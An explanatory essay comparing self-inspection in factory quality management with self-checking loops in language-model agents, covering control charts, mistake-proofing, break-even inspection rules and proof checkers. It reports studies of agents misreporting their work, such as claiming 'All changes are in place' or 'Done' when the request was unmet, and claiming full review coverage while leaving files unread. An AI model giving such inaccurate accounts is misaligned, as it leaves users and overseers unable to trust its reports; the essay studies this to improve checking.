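# Self-checking loops in quality management and in language-model agents: when they catch errors and when they pass them

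## What self-checking means in factories and in language-model agents

In a self-checking loop, whoever does a piece of work also inspects and corrects it. Quality management, the field concerned with keeping defects out of products and services, has studied such loops for about a century in factories, laboratories and hospitals. Language-model agents now use them too. A language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. An agent is a language model with tools attached, so it can read and edit files, run commands and use the results in its next step.

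A worker assembling a device with two push buttons has to put a spring under each one, and sometimes forgets. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, describe a remedy reported by the Japanese industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo. Before starting, the worker counts two springs from the bin into a small dish. After finishing, the worker checks the dish. If a spring is left, the device is missing one, and the worker installs it immediately.

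In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent whose user wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain on a web page. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, then ran a build, the step that turns source code into a working program. The build passed, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

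The worker and the agent each approved their own work, but the worker's check was more closely tied to the error. Unless someone miscounted the springs, a forgotten one will still be in the dish, whereas a build can pass whether or not the right controls have changed.

### Kinds of inspection

Inspection means comparing a piece of work with its specification and giving a verdict. The checker is whoever or whatever gives that verdict: a worker, an inspector, a test program or a language model. In self-inspection, or a self-check, the checker is the person or system that did the work.

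In a successive check, the next worker inspects the item before adding anything to it. ChampionX's *Improving Quality*, a manufacturer's account of its own plant, sets three criteria for these checks: they cover every item, someone who did not do the work judges the item objectively, and news of a defect goes straight back to the operator who caused it. The main argument for letting workers check their own work instead is speed. Grout and Downs explain that a worker who finds a defect in the unit just finished may still recognise what changed since the last good one.

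An independent check is stricter than a successive one because the checker reaches a verdict without seeing the first person's result or reasoning. Recounting a drawer of cash, for example, is an independent check only if the checker doesn't know the first total. A checker who has heard the total expects a particular answer, which makes the recount a primed check. Companies often call any inspection by a separate department independent, but an inspector who has read the worker's sign-off is not independent in this strict sense.

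Source inspection happens before the work instead of after it, and checks the conditions that cause errors. Grout and Downs give an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to the underside of a metal panel, out of the operator's sight. If the feed jammed, the machine ran its cycle without welding anything. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that current could flow only through a nut, and the machine stayed idle when no nut was in place.

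We can judge a checker by its catch rate, the share of defective items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good items it flags. Neither rate is enough alone, since a checker that flags everything catches every defect and one that approves everything raises no false alarms.

### Control charts and the Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle

Factories use control charts to tell whether a process has changed, which checking a single item cannot show. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces them to a chart that Walter Shewhart drew up for an AT&T production facility in 1924. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the average and two control limits that mark how far results normally stray from it. By convention, the limits lie three standard deviations (the usual measure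 of scatter) above and below the centre line.

IEEE's *Control charts* summarises Shewhart's idea that variation comes in two kinds. Common-cause variation is the routine scatter of a stable process. Special-cause variation has a specific cause that someone can find and remove. Minitab's *Using control charts to detect variation in a process* illustrates the difference with an experienced data-entry operator, who makes an occasional error, and an untrained newcomer, who makes many.

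An invented example shows how the chart separates them. Suppose an experienced clerk enters 200 customer records a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is four a day on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2, so the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. A day with seven errors is within the limit, so there is probably no particular cause for a manager to find. A day with fifteen errors is above it, so it makes sense to look for a cause, such as an untrained person filling in.

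The control chart is also a checker, and it can raise false alarms. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0027, or roughly one point in 370, for a stable process whose results follow the normal distribution. A pattern can indicate a problem even when every point stays inside the limits, such as 25 results in a row above the centre line followed by five below.

Control limits come from the past record of the process, not from what a customer will accept. The clerk's work is stable, but it will keep producing four wrong records a day. Correcting those records does not lower the 2% error rate.

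Lowering the 2% requires a change to the process, and the Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle is a standard way to make one. People plan a change and predict its effect, try it on a small scale, compare the results with the prediction, and then adopt the change, abandon it or repeat the cycle. In *Circling Back*, Moen and Norman (2010) trace the cycle to a 1939 book in which Shewhart arranged specification, production and inspection in a circle instead of a straight line. He likened the three steps to forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis.

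Japanese executives reportedly recast a later version of the cycle, by W. Edwards Deming, as Plan-Do-Check-Act. Deming called the result "the corruption PDCA". The Deming Institute explains his objection by distinguishing "check", which concerns whether the plan succeeded or failed, from "study", which compares the result with a prediction and may lead people to revise the theory behind the plan.

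Four people come up throughout this literature:

- Shewhart, of the Bell telephone companies, invented the control chart.
- Deming, a statistician, taught these methods in Japan from 1950 and, as University of Texas at Arlington's *Deming's 14 Points* records, urged managers to stop depending on inspection for quality.
- Joseph Juran, an engineer who started out in inspection at Western Electric, edited the field's standard handbook and treated quality as a job for management.
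- Shingo, who worked with Toyota, developed mistake-proofing devices such as the dish of springs.

### How an agent checks its own work

The agent's version of the loop is to generate, critique and revise. It took shape in two papers of 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model and three prompts:

1. The model receives the task and writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives the task and the answer, with an instruction to criticise it. Examples in the prompt steer it towards naming particular phrases and proposing concrete remedies.
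3. A stop rule ends the loop, either after a fixed number of rounds or when the criticism contains a signal to stop.
4. Otherwise the model receives the task along with all its earlier answers and criticisms, writes a new answer, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The critique is not an independent check, because it starts from the finished answer. It still raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and speeding up code, but scores on mathematics hardly changed.

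*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) spreads the work over several attempts at the same task. An actor makes an attempt and an evaluator scores it. A third component writes a short account of what went wrong, which goes into a memory that the actor reads before trying again. The evaluator can be a comparison with the known answer, a language model, a set of tests that the model wrote itself, or a simple rule. In a text-based game of household chores, the rule flagged an attempt if the agent repeated the same action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks using that rule over 12 rounds of trials.

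Present-day agents check their work as part of doing it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as working in three phases, which are gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code and run the tests again. In the basic form of the loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. The model that did the work therefore also decides when checking ends. The user then inspects the result by hand, though Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends giving the agent tools to see or measure the result and notes that quantitative checks make self-verification easier.

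This loop repairs the current item but does not by itself improve the process, which is the purpose of Plan-Do-Study-Act. A worker who finds a spring in the dish may remember it tomorrow, but each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation. Text carries over only through notes that the agent saved or instructions that the user wrote.

Where the critique gets its information matters a good deal. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the name "intrinsic self-correction" to a model revising its answer without outside information. They found that the models of the time often made their reasoning worse this way. External feedback is information the model did not produce. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, list program runs, search results and proof-checking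 software among its sources.

In practice, a check can be only partly external. When an agent writes and runs its own tests, the result comes from outside the model, but the model that wrote the code also chose what to test. If it misread the request, the code and the tests may share the misreading. How a statement is labelled can also affect whether a model catches an error in it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that most models they tested flagged the same wrong statement more often when it appeared as a user's message or stored memory than when it appeared as the model's own reasoning. And external feedback can be accurate but irrelevant, like the build result in the dropdown case.

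### Laundered errors

An error is laundered when it passes a check and people or programs then trust it because it passed. This can do more harm than not checking at all, since the record of approval leads later readers to look less closely.

Yang and colleagues describe a case with most of these features. An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to a shared repository and reported "Done." The tests and the push were real, but the code had gone to the main repository. The user's request concerned another contributor's copy, which remained unchanged. The user noticed only because the page for the proposed change still showed conflicts.

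How often this happens is harder to establish, because the dropdown and the misdirected push both come from a collection of cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem. The collection therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed. For a fairer estimate, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and compared them with the agents' logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). This measures how often agents issue undeserved approvals, but not whether the people who received them checked less.

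Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked at approvals that overstate the check behind them. They had agents built on twelve models review sets of files containing seeded defects, which are known errors planted to see whether a checker finds them. In 68% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 53% of those incomplete runs it claimed to have covered everything. Agents that made this false claim missed seeded defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The unread files probably explain most of that gap. What the claim adds is that the user has no reason to go back to them. (These agents were reviewing other people's files, so the self-reported part was the extent of the review.)

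The mathematics results from *Self-Refine* show the same risk inside the loop. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, yet Madaan and colleagues report that its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. If both figures describe the same set of answers, at least 19% of all answers were wrong but approved, or about three-quarters of the wrong ones. That model is now several generations old, but any checker that approves more answers than are correct must approve some wrong ones.

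A weak self-check can be worse than none if it makes a later reviewer less careful. Suppose a piece of work contains 20 errors and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so four get through. If a self-check first catches half the errors, ten reach the reviewer, along with a note that the work has passed. If the reviewer reads as carefully as before, two get through. If the note lowers the reviewer's catch rate to 50%, five get through, one more than without the self-check. In general, if a self-check catches a share *c* of the errors and the reviewer's catch rate goes from *r* to *r′*, the self-check reduces the number of errors that get through only if (1 − *c*)(1 − *r′*) is smaller than 1 − *r*.

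Both *c* and the fall from *r* to *r′* depend on how people set up the loop. Evidence from factories and hospitals concerns people, who get tired and have reputations to protect, so it applies to language models only as an analogy until experiments on models confirm it. For both people and models, the question is which conditions make a self-check catch errors and which make it pass them as correct.

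## Deciding whether to check and at what point in the work

Deming and Shingo both objected to relying on inspectors at the end of the line to sort bad items from good, although their advice about inspection appears opposite. Deming's third point for managers begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", and his remedy, in the rest of that point, was to build quality into the product in the first place. Shingo wanted workers to check every item they made.

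Ralston, Butler and Plenert quote a description of this dependence at one aerospace company. The joke there was that nobody ever really retired, because the retirees all came back to pick out the bad parts. Workers didn't worry about bad parts because they expected the final inspection to catch them.

Deming's advice became widely accepted, but Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, observes that final testing never completely disappeared, even in the car industry. The best manufacturers still test every engine before sending it to assembly, and people still look over the paint. Deming also allowed exceptions where nobody knew how to build the quality in, such as integrated circuits. Baudin adds lead shot, which manufacturers make by pouring molten lead through a sieve and then sorting the drops by how well they roll. According to Baudin, the main purpose of inspection in car plants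 shifted from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it. The handbook of Western Electric, the Bell companies' manufacturer, recommends both inspecting the product and checking the process.

Unlike Deming, Baudin also separates inspection from testing. Inspectors make mistakes, and they can take less responsibility when several of them inspect the same item. Properly calibrated automatic test equipment gives consistent results, but their relevance depends on the people who programmed it.

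### Shingo's three kinds of inspection

Shingo called the sorting of finished goods "judgment inspection" and cautioned against it much as Deming did. In informative inspection, people use what they find to change the process so that the defect does not come back. Shingo's ideal was source inspection, as in the General Motors welding example.

In *Informative Inspection and Daily Work*, Little describes informative inspection as the long route to improvement, because a defect has to occur before anyone can study and correct its cause. Source inspection is the short route because it catches the error before it becomes a defect. In a passage quoted by ChampionX, Shingo says "we absolutely cannot prevent" errors but argues that they need not turn into defects.

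Self-checks and successive checks are both informative inspection. Shingo introduced successive checks because factories often inspected work several operations after the error, when it was hard to find the cause. Moving the inspection to the next worker shortened the delay, and giving it to the worker who did the job shortened it again. If ten units are waiting between two workstations when a machine setting slips, the next worker will find the first bad unit only after the machine has made about ten more, while a self-check can find it immediately. Shingo's preference for self-checks therefore makes sense even if workers judge their own work no better than their colleagues would. Both kinds of check rank below source inspection, and Grout and Downs recommend them where source inspection is impossible or where people do not yet understand the process well enough to design it.

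A worker who forgot the spring may also fail to notice that it is missing when checking their own work. Shingo addressed this with the poka-yoke (Japanese for "mistake-proofing"), a device that either prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance. Workers in his system use these devices for their self-checks. The worker with the dish only has to see whether a spring is left, without judging the assembly. The devices also make it affordable to check every item. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* gives 112 examples, most of which cost less than $100 to put in place.

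These devices are best at catching omissions. Grout and Downs conclude that they are less effective than statistical control for defects that come from variation in a measurement. The dish shows that a spring is missing, for example, but not that the springs are gradually getting weaker.

Shingo's talk of zero defects is compatible with Deming's tenth point, which, as listed in the University of Cambridge's *Deming's 14 points*, tells managers to drop slogans asking workers for zero defects. Deming's reason was that most causes of poor quality lie in the system and outside the workers' power, and a dish or a wire through an electrode is a change to the system.

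The evidence for Shingo's method is weaker than its reputation suggests. Six Sigma Daily reports that Shingo turned away from statistical quality control because a Matsushita washing-machine plant in Shizuoka, which assembled 30,000 units a month, went a month without a defect in 1977. This is Shingo's own account of one plant, and Six Sigma Daily gives no earlier defect rate for comparison. If defects occur independently, 30,000 units without a defect is still consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 10,000. The plant also combined source inspection with mistake-proofing devices, so we can't tell how much the self-checks contributed.

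### When a check pays for itself

Deming had a rule for deciding whether to inspect incoming parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out. Suppose a fraction *p* of the parts are defective. Checking one part costs *k*₁. If a defective part gets into the product, it costs *k*₂ to take the product apart, repair it and test it again. A replacement part costs *k*, whenever someone finds the defect. The average cost per part is then:

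- with every part checked, *k*₁ + *pk*
- with no parts checked, *p*(*k*₂ + *k*)

The replacement cost cancels out, so checking is cheaper when the defect rate *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂. If a check costs $0.10 and an escaped defect costs $5, the break-even defect rate is 2%. Every part has the same chance of being defective, so if checking one part saves money, checking all of them does too. Deming called this the all-or-none rule.

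In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each, when a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were, so it lost the company nearly $0.30 per circuit, or almost $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would break even at an error rate of 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so it made sense to check every transaction.

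Integrated circuits were also Deming's exception to the third point, but the two cases are consistent. The chip manufacturer has to test because its process produces many bad chips, while the television manufacturer receives chips that have already passed that test.

The rule depends on a stable defect rate, so choosing "none" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the rate has not changed. It also assumes that a later test of the finished product will reveal every bad part and that the checker makes no mistakes.

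It is easy to drop the assumption of a perfect checker. Let *c* be the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *k*₃ the cost of one false alarm. For each part, the check now saves *pck*₂ and costs *k*₁ + (1 − *p*)*fk*₃. Setting these equal gives the new break-even rate:

*p* = (*k*₁ + *fk*₃) / (*ck*₂ + *fk*₃)

With a 60% catch rate, a 10% false-alarm rate and a cost of $1 per false alarm, this is 0.20/3.10, or about 6.5%, more than three times the rate for a perfect checker. These figures are invented, and real checkers' catch and false-alarm rates vary widely. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of the figures change, with an escaped defect still costing $5.

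| Checker | Break-even defect rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect, $0.10 per check | 2.0% |
| Catches 60%, no false alarms | 3.3% |
| Catches everything, 10% false alarms at $1 | 3.9% |
| Catches 60%, 10% false alarms at $1 | 6.5% |
| As in the row above, but the check is free | 3.2% |
| Catches 60%, 10% false alarms at $5, $0.10 per check | 17.1% |

When work is already good enough, even a free check loses money, because false alarms still cost money. The formula also leaves out the extra harm that a laundered error can do.

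A missed defect usually costs more the later it is found, which is another reason to check early. At General Motors, workers sometimes discovered a missing nut only when they tried to attach a part to a car that was already welded together.

### Checks before an agent acts

For an agent, source inspection means checking the conditions for an action before taking it. A program can reject a command whose inputs have the wrong form. It can also test a precondition, such as whether a file exists or which repository a push will reach. The agent that pushed its code to the wrong repository had run 225 tests, but a few lines of code comparing the destination with the one the user wanted could have blocked the push, much as the wire at General Motors kept the welding machine idle.

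This works only if the correct destination comes from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the request. If the agent misreads the request and then fills in the expected destination itself, the two will match and the check will miss the error.

The all-or-none rule helps decide where such checks belong. A wrong edit in an agent's working copy is easy to undo, but it is harder to fix once others have built on it, and deleting a database may be irreversible. If the cost of an escaped error rises from $5 to $500, the break-even error rate for a perfect $0.10 check falls from 2% to 0.02%. A check that wastes money during drafting can therefore be worth making just before a step that is hard to reverse.

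### When a model rereads its own answer

A false alarm can do more harm with a language model than in a factory. If a worker flags a good part, someone can look again and put it back, but a model that flags a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one, creating a defect. The last row of the table shows this case, where a false alarm does as much harm as an escaped defect.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered a question, then received its own answer with an instruction to reconsider it but no new information. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones. If a check costs nothing and spoiling a right answer is as bad as leaving a wrong one uncorrected,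 the extended rule reduces to comparing the model's initial error rate with harm/(harm + recovery).

Two of Zhang's results show why a good recovery rate is not enough. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, revision breaks even when about 13.5% of first answers are wrong. Only 10.7% were, so revision lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. But 83% of its first answers were wrong, well above its break-even rate of about 35%, so revision raised accuracy by 25.5 points.

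Across the whole study, always revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The formula suggests that rereading will become less worthwhile as models improve, unless the harm rate falls along with the error rate.

Outside information might make revision safer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared intrinsic and external correction on CorrectBench, a benchmark with about 100 questions from each of several tests of common sense, mathematics and programming. The table averages the results over the six tests that do not involve programming, and its last column leaves out GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Before correction, models scored only 18.6% on GPQA, less than guessing among its four options would get. Some of the large gains there may therefore come from fixing something other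 than reasoning, such as the format of the answers.

| Method | Source of feedback | Average change in score (points) | Average change without GPQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion without tools | The model | −11.4 | −13.8 |
| RCI | The model | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | The model | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| Self-Refine | The model | +8.0 | +5.2 |
| RATT | Outside sources | +3.5 | +2.8 |
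| Reflexion with tools | Outside sources | +5.7 | +5.2 |
| RARR | Outside sources | +6.5 | +4.2 |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of Reflexion, where adding tools turned a large loss into a gain. But Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed around external tools, so the version without them may be an unusually weak form of intrinsic correction. Self-Refine, which uses no outside information, did at least as well as any external method in the table. CRITIC, which does use tools, lowered the GSM8K score by 9 points, though it has results for only two of the tests. On these figures, the external methods are more consistent but not clearly better than the best intrinsic ones.

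In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from three of the harder tests and then revised its answers by one of two methods. With Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions about its own draft, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, which looks up evidence, it corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. The break-even error rates, above which revision corrects more answers than it spoils, are about 15.5% for Chain-of-Verification and 8.7% for RARR, so RARR can still help a model that is too accurate to benefit from Chain-of-Verification.

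Rereading works better when an answer has explicit conditions to meet. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which require setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is simple to check. Rereading removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model turned more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On broader tests of reasoning and knowledge, that figure reached 13.25%. A model rereading a SAT answer can check the conditions one by one, which is closer to direct inspection than to giving an opinion.

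The opposite happened with Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue and there is no single right answer. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell.

### Proof checkers and the specifications behind them

Compilers, tests and proof checkers are an agent's mistake-proofing devices, and like the dish, each detects only certain kinds of error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A model's opinion can therefore be useful where no device exists.

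A proof checker can give a much stronger guarantee than a test, because a proof can cover every input instead of a selection. The process has three steps:

1. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what must be true, such as "no input makes this program crash".
2. The language model writes a proof of that statement in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq.
3. The proof checker, an ordinary program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

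Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an especially good use of language models because if the model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. The length of a proof matters much less to the checker than it would to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could realistically review.

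Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to existing software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, explains that the specifications were converted automatically from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a size limit would cause a failure. It found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let data overflow its allotted memory.

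If Claude forgets that an input might be empty, it could easily forget again when rereading the code or writing its own tests. But a proof about all inputs has to cover the empty one, and the checker will reject a proof that omits it. The checker doesn't repeat Claude's mistake because it never relies on Claude's understanding of the program. Trying to write a proof may also expose errors that reading does not. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* summarises one project in which leading models missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs.

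The proofs guarantee only what their specification states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover particular entry points into each library, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A library that returns the wrong number without crashing or failing a built-in check could still meet the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people must also trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. Keles would prefer that people call software "formally verified" only when they name the properties that have been proved.

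In Anthropic's project the specifications came from existing tests. The risk is greater when a language model writes both the specification and the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude's output closely resembled the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method. The output passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

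A specification can also inherit an error from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Across two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that inherited an error from the code and 25 that were merely too weak. Outright verification failures were far more common, but they alert the user to a problem, whereas an inherited error can lead the checker to approve the bug.

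Translation into formal language can hide an error too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested translation systems on deliberately wrong steps of mathematics. One step stated that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. Tolmach and Klaus recount that one system translated it with *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. All the systems specially trained for translation often hid such errors, while general-purpose models did so significantly less.

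Feedback from a device can even cause the problem. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts who reviewed its work judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the students' correct steps and 18% of their incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the Lean version would not compile because the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The system had been told to preserve the student's meaning, but it revised the translation until it compiled. This corrected the slip, so Lean checked a statement the student had not written.

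For software, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can reveal a bad translation with little effort. It cannot show whether the specification describes the right behavior, so someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification.

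## Measuring how many errors the checker catches

Suppose a checker inspects 1,000 items, of which 100 are defective. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 80 of the defective items and 45 of the 900 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Twenty defects escape among the 875 items that pass, which is 2.3% of them. Of the 125 flagged items, 45 (36%) are good.

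Anyone running this process from day to day sees only the bottom row, and different situations can produce the same row. If 125 items were defective and the checker were perfect, it would flag 125 and pass 875. If 250 were defective and the checker caught half of them without any false alarms, it would also flag 125 and pass 875, but one in seven of the passed items would be defective. The number of items a loop passes therefore doesn't show whether the loop works. To find out, someone has to test the checker on items whose true condition they have established in another way.

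### Juran's formula and the figure of 87%

Joseph Juran's way of measuring an inspector was to have the same items inspected again. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* gives the formula:

accuracy = (*d* − *k*) / (*d* − *k* + *b*)

Here *d* is the number of defects the inspector reported, *k* is the number of those that were good items, and *b* is the number of defects the inspector missed but the second inspection found. In the example, the accuracy is (125 − 45)/(125 − 45 + 20), or 80%. Juran's "accuracy" is therefore the catch rate, which false alarms do not lower.

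*b* is the hardest number to obtain, because the second inspector makes mistakes too. The formula gives 80/96, or 83%, if the second inspector finds only 16 of the 20 missed defects, and 100% if the second inspector misses the same 20 defects as the first.

People in the field often say that human inspection is 80% or 87% effective. *A Lean Journey* attributes the 87% to Juran's studies of inspectors but doesn't name one, and no primary source for either figure has been found. The closest figure with a citation is in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, where See, Drury and colleagues give typical error rates of 20% to 30% and credit a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. An error rate can include false alarms, so it doesn't convert directly to a catch rate, though See and colleagues note that misses are much more common.

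They also give figures well outside that range. The error rate can be as low as one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. For liquid penetrant testing, where inspectors use a dye to look for surface cracks, they cite detection rates of around 50%. The 80% in the example is only an illustration, so it isn't safe to assume it for another process.

### The Sandia experiment on weapon parts

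Judi See's *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (2015) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories on how reliably inspectors judge parts for nuclear weapons. Her earlier briefing, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), describes the design. The inspectors came from five nuclear weapons sites and had regularly done visual inspection at work for at least a year. After training until they reached 90% accuracy, each examined 100 foil tabs, which could have creases, tears, deformed stake marks or other flaws. Some flaws required judgment, since a fold in the foil could be acceptable or not depending on its size.

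Inspectors spent about a minute on each tab, deciding whether it was defective, naming any defects and rating their confidence in the decision. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to about 90% depending on the type of defect. See called these results preliminary because 45 inspectors had been scheduled by then and another 30 were still to come.

If catch rates vary this much between kinds of defect, the overall rate depends on the mix. Suppose a checker catches 90% of creases and 10% of misaligned foils. If seven of every eight defects are creases, its overall catch rate is 80%. If a new machine makes the two kinds equally common, the rate falls to 50%, although the checker is no worse at finding either.

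The experiment also tested whether confidence ratings could identify items that needed a second look. In its second part, inspectors examined 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. See's preliminary view was that independently reviewing such items might improve overall accuracy. This method cannot catch a defect that the first inspector passed with high confidence, so its value depends on how well confidence tracks correctness.

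It is doubtful that a language model's stated confidence shows which of its answers need rechecking. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers. In five of the six, stated confidence either had no correlation with being right or was higher when the model was wrong. The test was narrow, with only three answers on one topic, but it is reason enough to check whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy before using it to choose what to recheck.

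See planned the analysis around signal detection theory, which separates an inspector's ability to tell good items from bad ones from their readiness to reject. The usual measure of ability is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the checker in the example, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A stricter checker with the same *d′* could catch 90% of defects, but its false-alarm rate would rise to about 11%. So a higher catch rate may only mean that the checker rejects more readily.

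### When defects are rare

See and colleagues list the defect rate among the factors that affect inspectors. Drury, a co-author, writes that human detection becomes ineffective where only about one item in a million is defective. Drury suggests instead watching the process for shifts that make defects more likely, as a control chart does. The paper does not give catch rates for the range between common defects and one in a million, so we can't use it to estimate how far a catch rate measured at 10% defective would fall at 1%.

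When defects are rare, most of the checker's flags can be wrong even if it performs as well as before. If the example had 10 defective items instead of 100, the checker would flag 8 of them and about 50 good ones, so 86% of its flags would be wrong. If one item in a million were defective, it would flag more than 60,000 good items for every defect it caught. A smaller share of the items that pass would be defective, but people who find that nearly every flag is wrong may stop acting on them.

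This arithmetic applies equally to people and models. Human inspectors also become less attentive when defects are rare, but this finding may not carry over to a model that judges each item in a new session, because the model has no experience of how rare defects have been.

### How to qualify a checker

Qualifying a checker means testing it before anyone relies on it. The basic procedure is:

1. Collect good and defective items whose condition someone has established by a more reliable method than the checker's own. Those verdicts are the known standard.
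2. Include seeded defects of every type that matters, as close as possible to the mix and frequency in real work.
3. Have the checker judge every item without knowing which defects are seeded or how many there are.
4. Repeat the trial with the items in a different order.
5. Compare the verdicts with the standard to get the catch rate for each type of defect and the false-alarm rate. Compare the two trials with each other to see how consistent the checker is.

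A 2010 PharmTech article on inspecting drug vials warns that without a standard for comparison, "measurement can and does run wild". Engineers who test components without damaging them call the catch rate the probability of detection and estimate it from specimens. They also use models to extend the results to new situations so that they need fewer specimens. PNNL, a US national laboratory, discusses this approach for nuclear power plants.

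A checker's measured catch rate depends on which defects are used to test it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on bugs from real software projects. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. The later bugs had already escaped at least one round of checks, so they were probably harder to see. A test built only from the first group would have overstated how well the reviewer finds bugs that other checks miss. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found.

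If a model will check its own work, the test should also include that model's own errors, because all six models in *Verification Mirage* (2026) accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

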